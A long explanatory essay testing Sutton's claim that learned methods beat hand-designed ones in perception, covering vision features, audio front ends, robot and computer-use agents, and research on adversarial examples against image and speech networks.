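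Vision supports Sutton's argument less clearly. He writes that the field has discarded the older idea of vision as a search for edges or in terms of SIFT features, but many first-layer filters in the 2012 network became edge detectors through training. Engineers had been right that edges matter, though learned detectors replaced the fixed ones they had written by hand. Sutton's advice still holds because it concerns how to build a system, but the filters suggest that human knowledge of vision was less mistaken than his essay implies.

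The qualifier "in the long run" also makes the conclusion hard to refute. If a hand-designed system performs better today, a supporter can always reply that learning has not caught up yet. Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, so his argument is mainly advice about where a research field should put its effort. An engineer who had to ship a product in 2008 was probably right to use SIFT, even though learned features overtook it in image classification four years later.

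### Why it helps to train every stage together

Learned features should be better than designed ones partly because the stages of a recogniser depend on each other. In the older systems, which LeCun (2013) diagrammed in his lecture slides, only the last stage learned from the right answers, and it could use only the information the first stage had kept. Cheaper computing power doesn't by itself explain the advantage of learned features.

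Suppose, to take an invented case, that a program has to tell ripe bananas from green ones using two measurements, brightness and yellowness. A ripe banana measures 0.5 and 0.8, and a green one 0.5 and 0.2. The front end combines the measurements into a single feature:

feature = u × brightness + v × yellowness

The last stage multiplies the feature by a weight w to produce a score, which should be 1 for ripe and 0 for green.

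An engineer who thinks only brightness matters sets u to 1 and v to 0. Both bananas then have a feature of 0.5, so the last stage has to give them the same score, whatever the value of w. The best it can do is score both 0.5. Using a larger last stage or adding a million more bananas like these two would not improve the result.

Training can now adjust all three weights, starting from the engineer's settings and w = 1. The ripe banana's score is 0.5 too low and the green one's is 0.5 too high. If the program measures error as half the square of the difference, backpropagation finds v's effect on the error by multiplying the difference by w and by the yellowness. That gives −0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = −0.4 for the ripe banana and 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the green one. The total is negative (−0.3), so raising v would reduce the error. The two bananas' effects cancel out for u and w.

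The program therefore raises v from 0 to 0.3 and leaves the other weights alone. The scores become 0.74 and 0.56, so the front end has begun to respond to yellowness, although nobody programmed it to. Further steps can separate the bananas completely. For example, with w still at 1, setting v to about 1.67 and u to about −0.67 gives scores of 1 and 0.

An engineer could easily repair this front end by hand. But the first layer of the 2012 network had tens of thousands of weights, and nobody could have worked out by inspection which ones to change so that the last layer would misclassify fewer dogs. Backpropagation works this out for every weight at once. *A Better Way to Learn Features*, a commentary in a computing magazine, notes that it does so with the chain rule of calculus. This amounts to repeating the multiplication in the banana example many times.

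LeCun's cheque readers of the 1990s already relied on joint training. A cheque reader has to both find where each handwritten digit starts and ends and recognise it. LeCun told Mitchell that his group trained all the stages together on examples that gave the correct sequence of characters but not their positions, so they could use errors in the final reading to adjust every stage. According to the 2014 survey *Object Recognition Using Deep Neural Networks*, the bank system read more than 10% of all cheques in the United States by the late 1990s.

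The banana example proves only that a fixed front end *can* lose something important. It takes an experiment to find out whether a particular one does, and how much the loss matters. One of the better experiments came from robotics.

### From naming pictures to acting on them

Before convolutional networks won at ImageNet, two teams in a DARPA programme for off-road robots used them to spot distant obstacles, according to the 2014 survey. The networks labelled the terrain, and other software decided where to drive. Using a single network to turn pixels into actions would be a harder test of learning.

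In 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the London company DeepMind trained a network to play Atari video games from the screen. It received the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and estimated the points that would follow each possible joystick move. No one labelled the right move. After each move, the program compared its estimate with the points it had just won plus 0.99 times its best estimate for the next screen. For example, if the first estimate was 5.0, the move won 1 point and the best estimate for the next screen was 4.5, the corrected value was 1 + 0.99 × 4.5 = 5.455. The difference of 0.455 was the error used to train every layer.

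The network beat earlier learning programs on six of seven games and an expert human player on three. Some of the earlier programs used hand-designed visual processing, such as separating moving objects from the background. In 2015 the group trained a new copy of the same design on each of 49 games, with the same settings. It reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. It scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before winning any points, so it almost never got a reward to learn from.

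Robot arms are harder to train because each attempt takes real time and can break things. In 2016, Sergey Levine and colleagues at Berkeley published a network that took a camera image and a robot's joint positions and output the turning force for each of the arm's seven motors. The robot learned to hang up a coat hanger, push a block into a shape-sorting toy, fit a toy hammer's claw under a nail and screw on a bottle cap. Training used the objects' known positions, but afterwards the robot had to locate them by camera.

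This group also tested joint training directly. In one version they trained the visual layers to locate the object, then froze them and trained only the control layers, which is roughly how a sensible engineer would divide the work. With the shape-sorting toy, the frozen version succeeded in 19 of 27 attempts and the jointly trained version in 26. With unfamiliar clutter in view, the frozen version succeeded 40% of the time and the joint version 87.5%. These are small numbers of attempts on one robot, but letting errors in movement reach the visual layers made a large difference, and little else differed between the two versions.

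Nvidia published a steering network the same year. Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues trained it on about 72 hours of human driving to predict the driver's steering from the camera picture. They never marked lanes or road edges in the pictures, yet some of the network's internal features came to respond to the outline of the road. Two extra cameras, mounted to the left and right, showed the road as it would look from a car drifting off course, and the engineers paired these pictures with steering that would bring the car back.

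On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. The group counted each human intervention as six seconds of human driving, so 98% means the driver took over about once every five minutes. This was impressive for 72 hours of data, but the car was still far from driving without a human.

### Robots and computer agents today

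The Atari, robot and steering networks each learned one kind of task from scratch, or nearly so. Researchers build newer robot models, called vision-language-action models, by taking a large multimodal model already trained on pictures and text from the web and training it further on recordings of robots at work. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, receives a camera picture and an instruction such as "pick up the apple". It outputs eight numbers in the same way that a chatbot outputs words: one to continue or stop, three to move the hand, three to turn it and one for the gripper. It succeeded 62% of the time in situations absent from its robot training, compared with 32% for its predecessor.

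In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 on chores such as putting dishes in a sink, in homes that were not in the model's training data. The developers had only about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots doing housework. Most of the other training examples came from different robots and the web.

General-purpose models can now guide robots too. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 78% success on robot navigation, and the others ranged from 48% to 70%. The study gives no score for people or for a specialised navigation system on this test, so it is hard to judge how good 78% is except relative to the other models.

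Agents that operate computers work on much the same principle. The model receives a screenshot, outputs a mouse click at certain coordinates or some keystrokes, and receives a new screenshot. It uses the buttons and menus designed for people, so it needs no special connection to each program. A common test, OSWorld, has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, and people succeed at about 72% of them. The best model scored 12% when the test appeared in April 2024. OpenAI's first computer-using agent scored 38% in January 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61% that September on a corrected version of the test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 75% in March 2026.

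In little more than a decade, networks trained by backpropagation went from labeling photographs to operating a spreadsheet from images of the screen. This progress supports Sutton's view about as strongly as anyone in 2019 could have hoped.

### Does it only work where data are plentiful?

Critics can answer that learning won where examples and computing power were abundant, which is weak evidence that it would win elsewhere. The history gives them some support. Hinton told Mitchell, in another episode of *Machine Learning*, that learning succeeded in speech before vision because DARPA's speech projects had produced large datasets. Vision had nothing comparable until ImageNet, and its creator, Fei-Fei Li, had trouble persuading colleagues that it was worth building. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," she said in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning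 boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The Atari program could keep generating examples for as long as its developers paid for the electricity, but a hospital with 300 scans of a rare disease can't produce more on demand.

Sutton replies that the scarcity of computing power is temporary. He argues that researchers reason as if they will never have more than they do now, so they use human knowledge to make up for the shortage. Hinton gives a similar account of the history of backpropagation since the 1980s.

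This is a good reply about computing power and a weaker one about data. Cheaper chips do not label pathology slides or fold laundry. The best answer so far is to borrow, as RT-2 and π0.5 do, by learning most of what a task requires from data collected for other purposes. How far borrowing goes is an empirical matter, and some results from Rasheed and colleagues bear on it. They compared general models with networks built for one kind of task:

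| Task (higher is better) | GPT-6 Astra | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in photographs | 89.1 | 78.4 |
| Outlining objects in photographs | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 57.1 |
| Locating objects in satellite images | 26.4 | 75.5 |

The general model leads on everyday photographs, which are abundant on the web, but trails badly on slides and satellite images, which are rarer. Scarce data may well be the reason, although the study measured performance and did not test for causes. The result counts against the claim that the most general method wins everywhere, at least as of September 2026. It does not favour a return to hand-designed features such as SIFT, because the specialised models are learned too.

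LeCun's position has become harder to classify. In an interview, *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, he called self-driving companies "a little too optimistic" for thinking that large networks could learn almost anything from data. He thought fully self-driving cars might be possible without common sense, but only with an enormous amount of engineering, and he expected the result to be as brittle as the vision programs that deep learning had replaced.

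In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton relied on human design as well as data. They wrote that even ImageNet was too small to specify the task of recognising objects, so their model needed "lots of prior knowledge" to make up for the missing examples. They supplied it by choosing a convolutional network, which reuses each filter across the whole picture because its designers assumed that the same features can be useful anywhere in an image.

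## The view that human design moved elsewhere, and the test from audio

Some people think that engineers never stopped designing perception systems and only changed which parts they design, and they often cite convolution as an example. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this case in *A Better Lesson* (2019), about a week after Sutton posted his essay. He pointed out that a convolutional network can recognise a dog anywhere in the frame because people built it to. He thought that making the network learn this ability would increase the computation needed for training "by many orders of magnitude".

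### What people still design

Brooks's larger claim is that learning moved the human work elsewhere but did not remove it. People still have to choose the network's structure, work out how to train it and label the pictures. He called the claim that such a system succeeds without people "sleight of hand".

One of his examples is colour constancy, the ability to see a white shirt as white in both daylight and yellow lamplight. Pixel values change with the light, so a program can't read an object's colour directly from them. Brooks blamed this problem for a well-known failure in which a network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He thought no person would make that mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Engineers could add a stage that corrects for the light, or label enough pictures for the network to learn the correction. Brooks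 argued that labelling the pictures builds in as much knowledge as adding the stage.

The view that human design moved elsewhere seems too strong. A labeller only has to recognise a stop sign, while an engineer designing features to detect one needs a theory of how light changes its colour. Labels are also easier to reuse. R-CNN, for example, detected objects using features trained on ImageNet's labels.

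Still, training a network involves many small decisions that resemble the old feature engineering. The designers of the 2012 network added mirrored photographs because they knew that a mirrored dog is still a dog, but mirroring a road sign would turn "keep left" into "keep right". A more recent example is Apertus 1.5, a Swiss multimodal model described in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). The team removed duplicate training pictures by comparing short codes computed from versions shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. On scanned documents this threw out good examples, because different pages with the same layout can get the same code, so the team switched it off for later document collections. Lowe had chosen SIFT's grid size by similar trial and error.

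Even "raw" pixels come from hardware and software that people designed. In most digital cameras, each point on the sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. Software estimates the other two from neighbouring points, so two-thirds of the colour values in a typical photograph are estimates. The camera then adjusts the colours for the light (a crude form of the colour constancy Brooks wanted), reduces noise and changes the contrast to suit human eyes. Saving the picture as a JPEG discards detail that people would hardly notice, especially in colour. A network trained on photographs from the web learns from images that have already been through these steps.

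Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu of Johns Hopkins University went further in *Deep Nets: What Have They Ever Done for Vision?*, which first appeared in 2018. They argued that vision needs more built-in structure because the number of possible scenes grows exponentially with the number of objects in them. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five kinds of object from 1,000, even before counting where each could be placed, and no dataset can cover them all. In one of their examples, pasting a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in the jungle led a network to label the monkey a person and the guitar a bird. Yuille and Liu favoured models that build objects and scenes out of parts, so that new combinations of familiar parts would cause fewer errors.

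Their arithmetic rules out memorising whole scenes, but a network could still learn reusable parts for itself, as the middle layers of a convolutional network do to some extent.

### Why audio is a cleaner test

Sutton's supporters can accept that people still design many parts of these systems. The disagreement is over whether learning could do the same job as well as the designed parts. To test this, researchers have to replace one designed part with a learned one and keep everything else the same. This is awkward with photographs, because the camera has usually discarded the original measurements. It is much easier with sound, because a recording keeps the waveform and the log-mel front end is a short formula.

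A one-dimensional convolutional layer can replace the formula. Each filter is a list of 400 weights, enough to cover 25 milliseconds of sound at 16,000 samples a second. It slides along the waveform as an image filter slides across a picture. Further steps measure the strength of the output, average it over about 25 milliseconds, and take the logarithm. With 40 filters and a new average every 10 milliseconds, the result has the same shape as a log-mel spectrogram, so the rest of the recogniser can stay the same. Backpropagation then adjusts the filters along with all the other weights.

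The main difficulty is phase, the position of a wave within its cycle. A tone of 1,000 hertz repeats every 16 samples. Suppose a filter's positive weights line up with the peaks of the wave, so its output is large. If the sound starts four samples (a quarter of a millisecond) later, the output falls to zero. If it starts eight samples later, the output is large and negative. A listener hears the same tone each time, but a network that used these outputs directly would have to learn that they represent the same tone.

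One solution is to use filters in pairs, with one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. If the first gives cos θ for a tone at phase θ, the second gives sin θ, and cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 at every phase. At 60 degrees, for example, the outputs are 0.5 and about 0.87, and their squares still add up to 1. Zeghidour, Usunier and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Filterbanks from Raw Speech for Phone Recognition*, used this to approximate the mel energy in band *n* at time *t*:

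M(t, n) ≈ (|x ∗ φ_n|² ∗ |φ|²)(t)

Here x is the waveform, φ_n is the pair of filters for the band, φ is the averaging window and ∗ means sliding one across the other. Forty pairs of filters, with 400 weights per filter, make 32,000 weights to learn.

The other common solution is max-pooling, as in the 2012 image network. A single filter sliding along the sound will line up with the peaks at some point, so its largest output within a window hardly depends on phase. Yu and Li (2018), in *Recent Progresses in Deep Learning based Acoustic Models (Updated)*, call insensitivity to small phase shifts the most critical requirement for working from raw waveforms. In both solutions, people design this insensitivity into the network, which then learns which frequencies to detect.

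### Learned filters against log-mel

The raw-waveform networks of about 2015 did not clearly beat the log-mel formula. Of the attempts that Yu and Li surveyed, only one improved on log-mel, and only slightly. That one came from Tara Sainath and colleagues at Google, who trained on more than 2,000 hours of speech and described their result as a match. They also initialized their filters as gammatones, which are formulas based on measurements of hearing.

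In 2017 Zeghidour and colleagues tried their paired filters on TIMIT, the collection of labelled sentences on which deep networks had first done well. The filters began as a close copy of the mel bands, and training then adjusted them. With a five-layer network, phone error was 20.6% with log-mel and 20.3% with learned filters. With their largest network, both had an error of 18.1%, and the learned version reached 18.0% when training also adjusted an earlier step that boosts high frequencies. On a test as small as TIMIT, the two methods were close to a tie.

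After training, the filters mostly kept their mel spacing, but their widths varied more, and some developed a sharp start and a slow decay, like filters in human and animal hearing. When both the filters and the averaging windows started from random values, phone error rose to 31.7%.

A year later, Zeghidour, Usunier and colleagues (2018) got a better result on a harder task in *End-to-End Speech Recognition From the Raw Waveform*. They trained on about 80 hours of people reading from the Wall Street Journal and used the same network behind every front end. The word error rate was 6.6% with log-mel and between 5.7% and 6.3% with eight versions of the learned filters. The best version started from random filters but had a fixed averaging window, so the network could learn the filters' shapes without the mel formula as long as people supplied the window.

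This experiment also suggests that earlier learned filters did worse than log-mel systems partly because they lacked a hand-designed step. Log-mel systems commonly rescale each band within a sentence to a standard average and spread, which the networks of 2015 did not do. A rebuilt front end of the 2015 kind had a word error rate of 8.8% without the rescaling and 6.0% with it.

The largest gain here, 0.9 percentage points, is about 50 words in a test of roughly 5,600. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 scored 3.6% on the same test with speech features and about 12,000 hours of training speech. It differed in other ways too, but the additional data probably mattered far more than a better front end.

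Front ends can also be adaptive, meaning that they keep adjusting while in use. Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?*, compared LEAF, a learnable front end whose filters stay fixed after training, with one that widens or narrows its filters about every 11 milliseconds. The inner ear makes similar adjustments. They ran both on eight tasks, and the adaptive version won on all of them. These are three of the results, with the same classifier throughout:

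| Task (accuracy, %) | Labelled clips | Adaptation switched off | LEAF | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sounds, 50 kinds | 2,000 in total | 49.8 | 51.2 | 64.8 |
| Emotion in speech, 6 kinds | 5,155 for training | 48.6 | 51.1 | 58.0 |
| Spoken commands, 35 words | 84,843 for training | 87.2 | 89.9 | 90.8 |

The study did not test a log-mel system with the same classifier, so its results don't show whether the designed formula would have performed worse. They do suggest that learning alone added little in LEAF's case, and Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier studies which found that LEAF's filters barely move from their starting values.

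They also removed parts of their own design and found that the system needed one hand-designed part but not another. Removing a hand-written rule that set filter width according to loudness barely changed accuracy on spoken commands, which went from 90.8% to 90.9%. Removing a first layer of fixed filters as well cut accuracy to 80.1%.

### What current systems take as input

Whisper, the speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, takes a log-mel spectrogram as input. The original version used 80 bands and the same frame length and spacing as a typical recogniser of 2008. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio, so a lack of data is unlikely to be why it kept the mel formula. Many later systems also kept it. For example, Google's two smallest Gemma 4 models pass mel energies through a separate audio network, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

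The 12-billion-parameter model in the same family comes about as close to Sutton's advice as any speech system has, because it drops both the formula and the separate network. It cuts the waveform into chunks of 640 samples, or 40 milliseconds, and multiplies each chunk once by learned weights to produce an input for the language model. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) describes how the model's 48 general-purpose layers do all the remaining processing.

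*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) examined what those layers learned. At the input, the model's numbers had little in common with log-mel energies, but by the third layer their similarity was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The model had learned something close to the engineers' formula, though it may have kept other information too. Sutton's supporters can argue that nobody had to program the formula, while Brooks's can reply that Google paid for an enormous amount of computation to recover something that fits in a few lines of code.

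So far the model transcribes worse than the two smaller related models. Harwath and colleagues quote word error rates of 23.9% for the 12-billion-parameter model and 11% to 12% for the small ones on GigaSpeech, a collection of speech from audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube. At translating speech into English, it is roughly level with the better small model, according to Google DeepMind's own scores. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the log-mel formula, because the small models also have a pretrained audio network and the models differ in size.

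Other systems of 2025 and 2026 replace the spectrogram with a learned codec, a network that compresses sound and restores it. Older codecs, such as the Opus format common in internet calls, depend on manual tuning and listening tests. *Discrete Audio Tokens* (Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts of a learned codec. An encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers. A quantiser replaces the list with the closest entry in a learned table, much as the bag of visual words matched each patch to a typical one. The entry's position in the table is called a token. A decoder rebuilds the sound from the tokens, and training adjusts all three parts to make the copy close to the original.

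Tokens are convenient because a language model can treat them like words. Apertus 1.5 takes in 40 audio tokens a second, each from a table of 4,096, which comes to 480 bits a second, compared with 384,000 for the uncompressed recording. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes Mistral's speech generator, which uses 37 tokens for each frame, at 12.5 frames a second. One of the 37 is meant to represent the words, and its training signal comes from a frozen copy of Whisper. Whisper takes log-mel as input, so log-mel is still indirectly involved.

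Learned tokens can also perform worse than the hand-designed mel spectrogram. In *MELD*, Yeh, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models of about the same size on 960 hours of audiobooks. Word error was 4.2% on clear recordings and 10.0% on harder ones with mel spectrograms, compared with 6.4% and 16.4% with codec tokens. The codec had learned to reproduce sound, and nothing in its training encouraged it to keep the information needed for transcription. This is the same problem that arises with other separately trained stages, but here the stage that discarded too much was learned.

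### The same test in vision

Vision researchers have run a similar test on convolution. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treats them like words in a sentence. A convolutional filter covers a small neighbourhood, but in a transformer every square can use information from every other square from the first layer. The network has to learn from examples which squares are neighbours and when that matters. It still processes every square with the same weights, so some of convolution's built-in assumptions remain.

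With ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures, transformers did worse than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million pictures, the two were about equal. With 300 million, the best transformer named 88.6% of ImageNet test pictures correctly on its first guess, and the best convolutional network 87.5%. So it took very roughly ten times as much data to make up for the missing assumptions. The best transformer needed only about a quarter as much training computation as the best convolutional network, contrary to Brooks's prediction that computation would rise.

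Within months, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook found a substitute for the extra pictures. They trained a transformer of nearly the same design on ImageNet alone, and it reached 81.8%, while a comparable one in the Google study had reached 77.9%. Most of the improvement came from a better training recipe, including heavier augmentation. This is good evidence for Brooks, because researchers had taken human knowledge out of the network's structure and then put it back through the training pictures.

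### What would settle it

The most informative experiment would train systems with and without one designed part, using the same data and computation, and repeat the comparison at several dataset sizes. If the part does something that learning can't replace, the system with it should keep its advantage as the data grow. If the part only reduces the amount of data needed, that advantage should disappear, and if it limits the system, the version without it should eventually perform better.

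In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled pictures and found that the networks matched published results for vision transformers with similar computing budgets. At that scale, convolution's built-in assumptions seemed neither to help nor to hurt much, which fits the idea that they mainly reduce the amount of training data needed.

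There is less evidence on log-mel. The 2018 experiment held the data and the rest of the network constant, but used only 80 hours of speech. A convincing version would use as much audio as Whisper did and remove the mel spacing, the averaging window and the rescaling one at a time. Harwath and colleagues likewise ask for comparisons of how much data and computing time models need with and without separate encoders. The existing results do not amount to a victory for learned filters, since most of the experiments kept the window and the rescaling.

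Accuracy alone would not answer Brooks, though, because his complaint was about the total resources a system requires. An experimenter would also have to record the hours people spent choosing the architecture, cleaning the data and tuning the training procedure. Published comparisons usually give the number of processors but omit those hours.

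## The view that the failures come from the method itself

Most of the comparisons so far tested networks on pictures and recordings much like those they had trained on. Some researchers think good scores on such tests are weak evidence of reliability. A network trained only to predict labels will use any cue that predicts them, including cues that no person would use or even notice. On this view, using any predictive cue causes both the network's success and its failures, so a better network trained in the same way would still have those failures.

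The earlier banana example shows how this could happen. Suppose every ripe banana in the training pictures has a price sticker and no green one does. The program gets an extra measurement, 1 for a sticker and 0 for none. At the same starting point as before, the total effect of yellowness on the error was −0.3. For the sticker, it is −0.5 × 1 × 1 = −0.5 from the ripe banana and 0 from the green one, so the program raises the sticker's weight faster than the weight for yellowness. Nothing in the calculation favours fruit over stickers, and the program will make mistakes in a shop that doesn't use them.

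### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network mislabel it. For the network that won ImageNet in 2012, the average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. People could hardly see the difference, but the network labelled all the altered pictures in the paper's illustration "ostrich". Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

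Random noise does much less damage than deliberate changes. A network still identified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when noise made them hardly readable. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large as that noise reduced accuracy to zero.

The group also tested whether the weakness depended on the particular training set by splitting 60,000 digits into two halves and training networks on each. Changes designed to fool a network trained on one half, when enlarged somewhat, raised the error of a network trained on the other half to 43%, while random noise of the same size gave an error of 2.7%. The two networks shared no training pictures, so they had probably learned similar weaknesses from similar data. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples occupy tiny, rare pockets among ordinary pictures, but said they did not understand them well.

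### Many small changes add up

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation. A linear classifier adds up its weighted inputs. If every input can change by at most ε, the sum moves furthest when each one changes by the full ε in whichever direction its weight favours. The sum then moves by

ε × m × n

where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs.

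A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and each input changes by 1/255 (one brightness step) in the direction that raises the weighted sum, the sum rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In a classifier that turns the sum into a probability with the usual S-shaped curve, that is enough to raise the probability of "dog" from 5% to 95%. If each input instead moved up or down at random by the same amount, the changes would mostly cancel out, and with equally large weights they would typically move the sum by only about 0.015.

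A deep network combines many sums, but the function max(0, x) applied between them leaves positive values unchanged, so Goodfellow and colleagues expected a network to behave much like a linear classifier over short distances. They showed that linear classifiers have the problem too. One that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% on altered digits that people could still read. The theory also explained why the same picture fools different networks, since networks trained for the same task should learn similar weights.

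In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin disagreed with this explanation, which they described as generally accepted. They pointed out that a larger picture also makes the original sum larger, so the change need not matter more relative to that sum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a picture and its altered copy lie in a single region where the network is exactly linear. The two lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in random ones.

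Other parts of the account have held up better. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single faint patterns that change a network's label on most photographs, which suggests that adversarial examples do not lie in scattered pockets. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched the space around 100 small photographs and found large, continuous regions of wrong labels close by. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the same pictures at several resolutions and found that networks were easier to fool at higher resolution. They leave open whether the cause is geometry, the pictures or the networks.

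The number of inputs can't fully explain the failures, because people also see detailed pictures and such changes rarely fool them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured in how many independent ways a picture can vary while a network still matches it confidently to one class. Real photographs of one kind of scene varied in roughly 20 ways. The pictures that CLIP, a network OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, matched strongly to a caption varied in more than 135,000, out of a possible 150,528. The figure was much the same when the caption was gibberish. If each class takes up so much of the space of possible pictures, any photograph is probably close to a picture that the network would put in the wrong class.

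### Training on labels that look wrong

The most direct evidence for this view comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They proposed that an adversarial change works by adding real but fragile cues for the wrong class. These cues help classify ordinary photographs, so a network trained for accuracy will learn them.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained an ordinary network, then altered each training picture slightly so that the network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and relabelled the picture with that class. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now be labelled "cat", and only the slight alteration supported that label. They then trained a new network on the relabelled pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

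The new network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the group gave every image the label of the class after its own, so all the dogs got the same wrong label. The visible cues now pointed consistently to wrong answers, but the new network still got 43.7% right. This lower score is the stronger evidence, because it's hard to explain how a network could reach it using cues that people can see.

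The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commentators successfully repeated the main experiment. One of them, Gabriel Goh, found that a few visible cues had leaked into the random version but saw no sign of this in the harder version.

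Nakkiran (2019) raised an objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, using altered pictures that fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. A new network trained on these pictures learned almost nothing about the true classes. So some adversarial examples are quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise, and that removing the quirks would still leave the examples that rely on useful cues.

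Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, have since repeated both experiments:

| Labels on the altered training pictures | Accuracy on normal photographs, 2019 | Same experiment, 2026 | 2026, with alterations that fool only one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 63.3% | 62.0% | 11.3% |
| Moved to the next class | 43.7% | 33.4% | 7.8% |

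They also estimated that, by the loosest of three criteria, about 64% of successful alterations were largely quirks when each input could change by only one brightness step. At eight steps, almost none were. So the useful but fragile cues matter most when an attacker can make larger changes.

Eric Wallace suggested another explanation in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. A new network can also learn a task from another network's ordinary mistakes, so perhaps it was copying the first network. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the effect also appears when the two networks have different designs, so the new one must be copying the cues and not the weights. That answer is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the cues would be useful to other kinds of learner. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that they are largely useless to networks trained in other ways,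 such as by filling in missing parts of pictures. This fits the thesis quite well, since it points to training on labels as the cause. CLIP is harder to reconcile with the thesis, because it learned from captions and is still vulnerable.

The cues may also be less strange than they first seemed. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reported that averaging the alterations from many networks revealed recognisable shapes, including a frog.

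### Is it the labels, the network or the amount of data?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is still no widely accepted explanation of adversarial examples. They start from the idea that a network stores more features than it has units, so the features have to overlap. In their account, the overlap does little harm with ordinary pictures, which activate few features at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many features that together produce a large false signal for another.

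In tests on toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, tighter packing made the networks easier to fool. Adversarial training, which means training on altered pictures with their correct labels, reduced the packing. In a real image network, only the effect of adversarial training could be tested, and the evidence was indirect. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that packing is enough to cause the weakness but isn't the only cause. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts: adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile cues, which leaves it fewer features to pack. If packing is the main cause, the view that the failures come from the method itself is weaker, because the fault would lie partly in the network's limited room.

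A shortage of data could also be responsible. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a task in which each input has one tiny measurement and many large ones, each +1 or −1. The sign of the tiny measurement always gives the right label. The large ones also determine the label, but only through an arbitrary table with one entry for every combination of their values. With 20 large measurements, the table has 2²⁰, or about a million, entries. A program can score 100% by reading only the tiny measurement, but an attacker can easily erase it. To resist the attack, the program has to learn the table, which requires examples of most of the combinations.

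Prach and Lampert found something similar in CIFAR-10, which contains real photographs rather than arbitrary tables. Faint patterns that account for a tiny part of the variation between pictures were enough for good accuracy, but small changes could erase them. Larger training sets also made their networks harder to fool, which counts against the strictest version of the thesis, although the amount of data needed may be impractical.

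### Altered objects and sounds

The early experiments changed image files directly, and critics doubted that the effect would persist in photographs of real objects. In 2017 Jiajun Lu and colleagues at the University of Illinois photographed altered road signs from different distances and angles. Most of the alterations stopped working, and the group concluded that they posed little danger to self-driving cars.

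Anish Athalye and colleagues at MIT soon showed that some alterations still fool a network when the object is photographed from various angles. They 3D-printed a turtle with a modified pattern on its shell, and a standard ImageNet network labelled it a rifle in 82% of the photographs. The stop sign that Brooks cited came from a similar study, in which Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real sign.

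In 2018 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner at Berkeley altered recordings so that a version of Deep Speech transcribed whatever phrase they chose, while people heard almost no difference. The attack failed when a loudspeaker played the recordings into a microphone. Other groups later made sounds that still worked when played in a room.

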